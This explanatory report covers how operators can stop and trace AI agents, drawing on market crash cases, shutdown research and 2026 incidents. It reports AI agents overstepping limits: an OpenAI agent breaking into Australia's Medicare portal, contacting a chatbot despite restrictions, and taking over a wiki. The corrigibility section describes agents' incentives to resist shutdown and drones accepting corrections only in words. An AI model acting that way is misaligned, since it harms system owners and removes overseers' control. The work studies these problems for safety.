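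Suppose, as before, that the misread list leads to six bad orders an hour, each costing the firm $500. A clerk notices after 60 minutes, the supervisor takes 20 minutes to decide, and staff need 10 minutes to close the programs. In that hour and a half the agents place nine bad orders, costing $4,500. A button that closed the programs instantly would have prevented one of them, while noticing the fault after 30 minutes instead of 60 would have prevented three.

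Now suppose that half the orders come from helper agents on another company's service. After the firm shuts down its own programs, the helpers still place three bad orders an hour. If nobody discovers the helpers for three hours, they will place as many bad orders after the shutdown as all the agents placed before it.

Revoking credentials would stop the helpers too, as long as they use the firm's credentials and the suppliers' sites check them for every order. But an agent that loses its credentials halfway through an order can't finish or cancel it. The firm can avoid this by keeping a separate clean-up credential that can cancel orders but not place them.

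Shavit and colleagues discuss an agent that is shut down while arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two invitations. They suggest that an agent should always prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. Similarly, before asking three suppliers to reserve forty chairs, a purchasing agent could save a cancellation message for each supplier. Fallbacks become harder to maintain as the work gets more complex, and some may need another agent to carry them out, which the operator then has to control as well. Shavit and colleagues also say that the original user should be able to stop every agent that an agent has started. To do that, the user needs a record of each handover, made when it happens.

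How much the firm can undo depends on the action. Staff can restore an earlier version of a file (a rollback), but only on systems the firm controls. They can cancel an order if the supplier or the contract allows it, and they can return delivered chairs if they pay for transport. If an agent has told a seller the firm's budget, the seller will still know it after the shutdown.

### One application and the whole network

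Faisal Hoque says in Communications of the ACM that a kill switch can exist for one application but not for all AI. Such a switch needs somebody with both the authority to stop a system and a technical way to do it. The purchasing firm has both for its 200 agents, but nobody has either for the agentic internet, where agents use different models and run on machines with many different owners. These agents share a network that also carries hospital records, payments and the messages people would need to coordinate a shutdown. Hoque divides responsibility for agents among platform vendors, governments, developers and users, and the article expresses doubt that all of these could agree on limits.

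There are switches of intermediate size, however. A developer that provides its model over the internet can refuse requests from one customer or from all of them. Shavit and colleagues propose that the system deployer and the owner of the data centre or chips should also be able to stop an agent, in case the user can't or won't. These parties can stop more agents than one operator can, but they know less about what each agent is doing. To use this power sensibly, they would need to know roughly what is running on their machines, which threatens users' privacy. They also can't stop a freely available model that somebody runs on their own computer.

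Hoque is therefore right that no single switch covers everything, though many agents could have more than one switch. An outsider who wants an agent stopped still has to trace it to someone who controls a switch.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best documented cases of automated systems failing faster than people could respond. On 6 May 2010, major US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Much of the summary concerns the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

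| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price fell by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings; the price fell by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
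| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price stabilised and soon began to rise |
| About 2:51 | The seller's program finished |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other traders' computers passed the same contracts back and forth, the volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. The same company had made an earlier sale of at least this size with a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours.

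The pause came too fast for any person to have ordered it. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate that the contract fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before it. The pause stopped trading in the contract but didn't stop the seller's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the other 40,000 afterwards. The pause helped because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return.

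People disagree about how much the large sale mattered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, points out that the sale made up less than 5% of total sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market worked properly, but CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also concluded, in the statement *Crash Cart*, that "there was no one culprit".

Other pauses did harm. As prices fell, many trading firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but a significant number then withdrew from the market, leaving almost no buyers for some shares. Many trades went through at absurd prices, some at a penny a share or less and others as high as $100,000. Similarly, if a hundred firms gave their purchasing agents the same trigger for stopping, a supplier might lose all its customers in one minute.

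The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from their level at 2:40 p.m. They could reverse trades across many firms because the exchanges had rules that bound both sides of a trade. However, someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back, and traders complained that the process wasn't transparent. Uncertainty about which trades will stand can make people less willing to trade, so regulators afterwards approved more objective standards.

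### The trading halts that followed

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of automatic pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% in five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the pause came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one erroneous trade could set it off. In May 2012 the SEC therefore approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators had in effect moved from stopping trading after a bad action to setting a limit beforehand, with a stop as a backup.

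Market-wide trading halts already existed in 2010, but none was triggered on 6 May. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. According to figures that Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, gave the Senate, the Dow was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, which left it about 9% down. The revised rules of 2012 use the S&P 500 and lower the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes if they are reached before 3:25 p.m., and the third stops it for the rest of the day. Under these rules, a 9% fall in the S&P 500 at 2:47 p.m. would have triggered a halt.

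### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a fault on 1 August 2012 lost the firm more than $460 million. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held old code that no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

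From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent 97 emails about an error in the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

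Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse because incoming orders then activated the old code still on those servers.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its eventual loss was more than $10 million per minute of trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

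Staff could have limited the loss by disconnecting the system before they understood the fault. But this software normally handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, so stopping it would also have cut off legitimate customers. An employee without clear authority might well hesitate to do that. The purchasing firm can make the decision easier by authorizing a named person, in writing and in advance, to stop the agents on suspicion. It should also rehearse its rollback on a test copy, since the version staff go back to may be the faulty one.

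### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Knight is more like the purchasing firm than the whole market is, because one company owned the software and could have disconnected it. But Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas the 200 purchasing agents take 100 actions a minute, so a person has more time to respond. Purchasing agents also do more varied things, such as writing messages, and their mistakes may be harder to recognise than a huge position in one account.

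An open network of agents lacks most of the exchanges' other advantages. An exchange can pause all trading in a contract because every trade passes through its software, and it can tell from the price within seconds that something is wrong. There is no equivalent measure of whether the world's agents are behaving normally. Shavit and colleagues suggest automatic shutdowns modelled on market halts, triggered by signs such as a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts, but they don't test whether any such sign is reliable. An exchange can also cancel a trade for both sides, but some things an agent does, such as publishing a secret, can't be undone.

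### When developers pause their own models

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

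Anthropic described a narrower stop in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company halted hacking evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Whether the evaluations have resumed is unconfirmed.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In late September, the Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it was pausing all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to a 20 September incident in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional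 safeguards in place. Whether that has happened is unconfirmed.

These pauses show that developers can stop work on a very large scale and choose which part to stop. They provide less evidence about stopping in an emergency, because a company can take days to plan the suspension of a training programme, while a supervisor may have only minutes to stop an agent. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when it was safe to continue, so outsiders had to rely largely on their word.

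### Wrong shutdowns and partial ones

A shutdown can do more harm than the fault it is meant to end. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. Even an ordinary halt affects people who did nothing wrong. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a data centre stopped trading on CME's futures and options markets, and investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025) reported no trades in S&P 500 futures since 03:44 GMT. The planned five-second pause of 2010 gave traders time to reconsider, but an unplanned halt with no known end leaves them unable to trade on that market, even to reduce their risk.

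A stop button can also be misused. A competitor who gained access to the purchasing firm's button could cut off its supplies without changing any orders, and a false report of a fault might have the same effect. Shavit and colleagues ask what restrictions would keep shutdown powers from being abused, but don't answer the question. The firm could let any supervisor pause the agents for an hour but require two people for a longer stop. It should also record who pressed the button, and keep the means of restarting the agents where an intruder with access to the button can't reach it.

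A firm should stop its agents more readily when stopping them costs less. Suppose pausing all 200 agents costs the firm $600 an hour in delayed work, while a real fault costs $3,000 an hour. Pausing them during an investigation is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 600/3,000, or 20%. If the firm instead blocks only orders and payments, and lets the agents keep reading catalogues and drafting, the delay might cost $150 an hour. This partial stop would be worthwhile if the chance were above 5%, so staff could use it on much weaker evidence.

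Sahoo proposes a sequence of partial stops for military agents, based on a running score of human control. Software outside the agent enforces these stops. The last column adapts the idea to purchasing.

| Control score | Sahoo's response | In the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal work | Agents order within their caps |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | More frequent checks | A supervisor reads a sample of orders every hour |
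| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only | Agents can read and draft, but not order or pay |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Explicit permission for each action | Agents ask before every step |
| Below 0.2 | A predefined safe state | Agents stop, and saved messages release any reserved goods |

In Sahoo's proposal, an agent that misses a scheduled check-in with its operator is limited to reversible actions until contact resumes. The restriction begins automatically, so it works even if the supervisor has fallen asleep or lost the connection. Each agent also has an irreversibility budget. Every action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and when the total reaches the budget, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue.

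The score and its thresholds are based only on an invented mission. Limiting agents to reading and drafting also has a weakness, since a drafted order may still go out if someone later approves it without checking.

### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. An agent can lack it without feeling fear or wanting to live. If its goal is to obtain forty chairs by Friday, it will probably fail if it is shut down on Wednesday, so a plan that makes shutdown less likely serves the goal better. The same applies to a correction that would replace the goal.

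In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what people want can give an agent a reason to accept a shutdown. Another idea is to reward the agent for stopping, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and s for stopping when told to, and would finish with probability p if nobody interfered. An agent that maximises its average score prefers to continue when p is greater than s and to be stopped when p is less. With s = 0.5, an agent that has almost completed an order (p = 0.9) has a reason to avoid a shutdown, while one that can't find a supplier (p = 0.2) has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent is indifferent only when s equals p, and p changes throughout the task. Even an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

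Like the off-switch game, this calculation shows a possible incentive but doesn't predict what an agent built on a language model will do. Still, developers train agents to finish difficult tasks, and that persistence can conflict with an order to stop. In tests, models have not always complied with such orders.

An agent may also accept a correction in words while changing little about what it does. In Sahoo's invented mission, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo measures the effect of a correction as

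actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour,

which is 0.4 here. Dividing this by the target of 0.6 gives a score of 0.67, which would by itself lead only to more frequent checks. The drones lose the right to take irreversible actions because a separate measure, of how far their beliefs differ from the commander's, has fallen to 0.58. That is too lenient for an order to stop, since a purchasing agent that cancels 40% of its payments hasn't stopped.

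Shavit and colleagues recommend that developers give agents the primary goal of shutting down when asked, and that agents be unable to tamper with a shutdown. They allow that giving shutdown top priority may be infeasible in some situations, such as a life-threatening emergency. Letting the agent decide when such an exception applies is risky, because a malfunctioning agent may misjudge what counts as an emergency. It is safer for the operator to decide in advance which agents need a replacement ready before anyone stops them.

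The purchasing firm can test its arrangements with a drill. Staff start several agents on dummy orders, let them hand work to helpers, and then press the button without warning. They time how long the payment service keeps receiving requests, and an hour later they look for helpers or credentials that are still active and chairs that are still reserved. Sahoo suggests also sending running agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine instructions. For example, a supervisor might tell an agent to switch to another supplier with the same price, then check which supplier receives the order.

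## Tracing an agent to a responsible person

A stop button protects outsiders only if they can reach the person who can press it. Suppose one of the purchasing firm's agents develops a fault at night and sends a small furniture maker the same order every ten minutes. The firm could halt the agent within seconds, but nobody there has noticed the fault. The furniture maker can refuse the orders or block the address they come from, but the agent may return from another address or move on to the next supplier. To end the problem, the furniture maker has to find out whose agent it is and then reach someone who can stop it.

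Either step can fail. In July 2026 Hugging Face locked out the agents attacking it without knowing who ran them, and OpenAI's evaluation continued for days. Knowing the operator's name wouldn't have helped much if the only contact had been a sales office that was closed until Monday.

### How authority passes along a chain

Most designs for tracing agents rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody alters the text, the check fails.

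Suppose a manager asks an agent to buy forty chairs and have them delivered, and that agent delegates the delivery to a second agent run by another company. The chain of delegation then contains two signed grants of authority.

| From | To | What the grant allows | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Purchasing agent | Chairs and delivery, up to $5,000 in total | Two hours |
| Purchasing agent | Delivery agent | One delivery for this order, up to $200 | 30 minutes |

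1. The manager signs the first grant, which names the firm, the limits and the purchasing agent's public key.
2. The purchasing agent's harness holds the matching secret key. It signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the grant can't use it.
3. The harness signs the second, narrower grant and attaches the first.
4. The delivery agent asks a carrier's website to collect the chairs for $180, and sends both grants with the request.
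5. The website checks the signatures, confirms that the second grant stays within the first and that $180 is within the limit, and makes sure that neither grant has expired and that nobody has revoked either of them.

If every check succeeds, the website accepts the booking and keeps the grants as a record. A carrier with a complaint can then use the record to identify the firm. The carrier also needs a contact who is on duty, so the grant should include one.

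Checking each chain separately isn't enough when an agent delegates many times. If the purchasing agent gives thirty delivery agents $200 each, every chain is valid, but together the agents can spend $6,000, so the firm still needs a cap on their total spending.

Revocation involves a compromise too. The website can check every booking with the firm's server. This detects a revoked grant immediately, but it doesn't work when the server is down. If the website instead downloads a list of revoked grants every 15 minutes, an agent can keep acting for up to 15 minutes after the firm has withdrawn the agent's authority.

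Longer chains are also more likely to have gaps in their records. If each handover independently has a 95% chance of leaving a complete record, a chain of five handovers will have a complete record only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Even a complete record shows only that the manager granted some authority, not that the agent is using it as the manager intended.

### Proposals before the standards bodies

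Agents from different companies can use such a chain only if websites agree on its format. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) describes several efforts that could lead to an agreement. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, has an authorisation framework based on OAuth, a widely used system that lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. Agent2Agent, which Google developed and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents from different vendors find one another and coordinate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is receiving proposals for agent identity and verifiable delegation. Some would tie together each agent's identity, permissions and place in a chain of several agents.

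Developers can already use the two protocols, but the IETF drafts are proposals. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the contributors to the Singapore Consensus, still listed infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents as a research priority.

An OAuth standard for exchanging credentials, published in 2020, can record everyone in a chain of delegation. But under its rules, the receiving service must decide on access based only on the person the agents act for and the agent making the request. Any agents in between are listed for information only. The purchasing agent could therefore appear in the record without affecting whether the carrier accepts the booking.

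### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has agreed to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. The protocol uses mandates in two ways. If the buyer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the buyer signs the exact goods and price. If the buyer will be away, they sign an instruction beforehand that sets limits on things like price and timing, and the agent may buy anything within those limits.

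Signing the basket approves a specific purchase, while signing the instruction sets a limit in advance. A signature doesn't fix the weaknesses of either method. Human review is often weak, and when a manager signs baskets without reading them, the signature shows consent but gives little evidence of judgement. A broad instruction to buy "office furniture, up to $5,000" would allow an agent to buy forty chairs for an office of twelve people.

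Mandates are most useful in a dispute. If the firm claims it never agreed to $110 a chair, the seller can produce the signature. The seller can't change the price afterwards without invalidating the signature, and the agent can't exceed the price unnoticed if the payment company checks the mandate. But the protocol is voluntary, so it protects a buyer only where sellers and payment companies use it. Even with a signature, who bears a loss depends on contracts and consumer law.

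### Attribution without accountability

Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that the work on identity, delegation and authorisation is creating an "authority layer" for the internet. This layer should show which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission and for how long, and let people withdraw that permission. But they warn that if the chain through agents, platforms and tools becomes opaque, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice."

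Suppose the delivery agent books forty lorries instead of one, each with a different carrier. Every carrier sees a valid grant for one delivery, and the records show exactly which agent made the bookings. The delivery company says its software worked as advertised and the purchasing agent's request was ambiguous. The purchasing firm says it authorised one lorry. The developer of the model points to terms of service that make its customers responsible. Thirty-nine carriers have made a wasted journey, and they still don't know whom to bill, even though they can identify the agent that booked them.

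Komaitis and Chowdhury's article is an opinion piece and doesn't propose a rule for dividing responsibility. They ask what choice people have when powerful companies take part in negotiating it. A large platform can write terms that leave the smallest party with the loss, and better records would then only make it easier to collect from that party.

Tang and Saadé (2026) examined the same problem in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, an April 2026 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They distinguish between identifying the source of an action and being able to act on that knowledge. Identifying the source is hard because today's records centre on accounts, while an agent may log in once, take thousands of actions across several services, and act for more than one person. They want records of who authorised the agent, how its configuration changed,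 which policies governed it and where it ran. They compare these records to a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program.

Even when investigators know which agent acted, they may not know whether somebody misconfigured it, an attacker took it over, or it lacked a safeguard. The person or organisation responsible could be the developer, the hosting platform, the organisation that deployed the agent, the person it served or the attacker. Without knowing who was responsible, a victim can often still disconnect a system or repair a weakness, but can't easily claim compensation.

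Existing law only partly helps. According to Tang and Saadé, liability usually depends on whether someone could foresee the harm, authorised the action and had control, and agents complicate all three. They also cite the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as a sign that large organisations can't escape responsibility by blaming a supplier's technology, though that case didn't concern agents.

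How the law assigns responsibility also affects how people use agents. Tang and Saadé expect that organisations will adopt agents cautiously if they bear all the responsibility, and that platforms will severely restrict agents if the platforms bear it. If it's unclear who is responsible, victims may have no recourse. Some of the people Tang and Saadé consulted suggested assigning responsibility in advance, much as product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for certain defects. The analysis, funded by Microsoft, draws on interviews and workshops and doesn't measure how well any of these arrangements works.

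In the lorry example, a rule could make the purchasing firm pay the carriers first and then recover the money from the delivery company if that company was at fault. The carriers would have one party to approach, and the firm would have a reason to choose its partners carefully. The rule would fail if the firm had no money, so agents with dangerous powers might also need insurance.

### The Medicare portal

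Tracing an agent can take longer than stopping it. On 18 June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. The model had been asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics.

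Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. It retrieved public and non-public data.

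| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and the government doesn't detect it |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access, after reviewing billions of runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check of the mailbox |
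| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 19 September | The offices of the Prime Minister and several ministers learn of the incident, as does the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the access in its records, then waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia. Services Australia took the portal offline more than five days after receiving the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

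OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

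A signed identity would have helped here only if the portal had recorded it and someone had checked the record. Only its operator could trace the agent, and the search was laborious. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for possible similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It would be easier to record which outside systems an agent accesses while it runs, and to raise an alert when one isn't on a list of permitted systems.

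The case also shows that operators need to be able to reach the people their agents affect. OpenAI knew which website its agent had entered, but it wrote to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. A published contact for urgent reports, with someone on duty, would have shortened the delay by about a day and a half, but it wouldn't have prevented the weeks in which OpenAI sent nothing.

The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But early assurances were not entirely reliable. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence of access to credentials, but its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said in the passages IT-Online quotes that the model had retrieved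 some. Marles had also described the agents' contact with three other Australian websites as entirely normal, but OpenAI later said one of those sites had returned configuration data and logs.

Nobody has faced legal consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose full text it kept secret. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty and sets no start date.

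The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would address the accountability gap because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company had intended the break-in. Its effect would depend largely on what courts accepted as reasonable steps.

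### Privacy, open access and agents without identity

An identifier that helps a furniture maker contact the firm whose agent placed an order could also help websites track a private person. If someone's agent presents the same identifier to a shop, a clinic and a political forum, the three could combine their records of its visits. People can now read much of the web without giving their names, and they would lose this if every agent had to name its user.

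An outsider may not need the user's name to get an agent stopped. The company that provides a personal agent could give it a different identifier for each website, keep a record linking those identifiers to the user's name, and suspend the agent when someone reports a fault. It would disclose the name only under a stated procedure, such as a court order. Similarly, a witness can report a car by its number plate without learning who owns it.

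This arrangement makes the provider powerful. Its list of users would be valuable to thieves and governments, and if websites checked with it at every visit whether a grant had been revoked, it would learn which websites each agent uses. Websites could limit what the provider learns by downloading the list of revoked grants instead, but they would then respond more slowly to new revocations.

Requiring agents to identify themselves can also close parts of the web. Pattison and Boulos point out that platforms already block or degrade agents' access. Websites that accepted identities only from a few large companies would shut out small developers and people who run a freely available model at home. Komaitis and Chowdhury want agents and platforms to remain interoperable so that users aren't locked into one of them.

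Criminals will not sign their agents' requests honestly under any standard, and websites can't reliably recognise unsigned agents. Tang and Saadé note that agents can behave enough like people to defeat both CAPTCHAs and software that looks for unusual activity. They also warn that attackers may plant false evidence, and a stolen key would make an innocent firm look responsible.

A website can base the identification it requires on what a visitor wants to do. It could let anyone read public pages, but require either a signed grant or the ordinary login and payment checks before accepting an order. The seller would then know whom to call about most faulty orders. This would help with mistakes by honest operators, who have a reason to identify their agents. The site would still depend on its own security to protect it from hostile operators.

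### Who is legally bound to keep control

The clearest legal duty of human control is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but they would not cover one that buys chairs.

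These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

As worded, Article 14 requires effective human control. A company that has one clerk approving 300 requests an hour would struggle to call its oversight effective. However, the article sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, and developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A company could therefore point to a stop button, a training certificate and a written procedure without measuring whether its staff notice errors.

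Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They recommend that governments work with outside evaluators to test whether required features, such as a way to interrupt an agent, work as expected. They caution that requiring a user to watch an agent doesn't guarantee attention or control, so evaluators would also have to test whether users pay attention and can control the agent.

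The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, though this duty doesn't oblige them to keep control. Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki, but wouldn't say when. The reporting categories may not suit agents well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither neatly. Fortune found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

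Singapore relies mainly on guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends that organisations make people meaningfully accountable for agents and audit whether human oversight remains effective. This comes closer than Article 14 to calling for evidence that control works, but the framework is voluntary.

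Banks in Singapore also have guidance from their regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB describes it in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times. MAS urges banks to apply controls in proportion to the risk. A separate framework covers how to authorise an agent's actions, record them and pass them to a person. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when assessing a bank.

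Pan argues that a bank should be able to say which risk each human checkpoint controls, and should look for evidence that people there catch serious problems or change what the agent does. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent, so a checkpoint that catches nothing is an expensive formality. But Pan accepts that a bank may need to keep some checkpoints for audit or accountability even if people there rarely intervene, though the human control they provide would be mostly nominal.

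The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and has also sought comments on agent identity and authorisation. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. They could make an agent easier to trace and its credentials easier to revoke, but they don't oblige any operator to have a person ready to act on a complaint.

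The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. As reported, its terms do not require that a person be able to stop a particular agent. An auditor could test for this with a drill, but a company would break no law by failing it.
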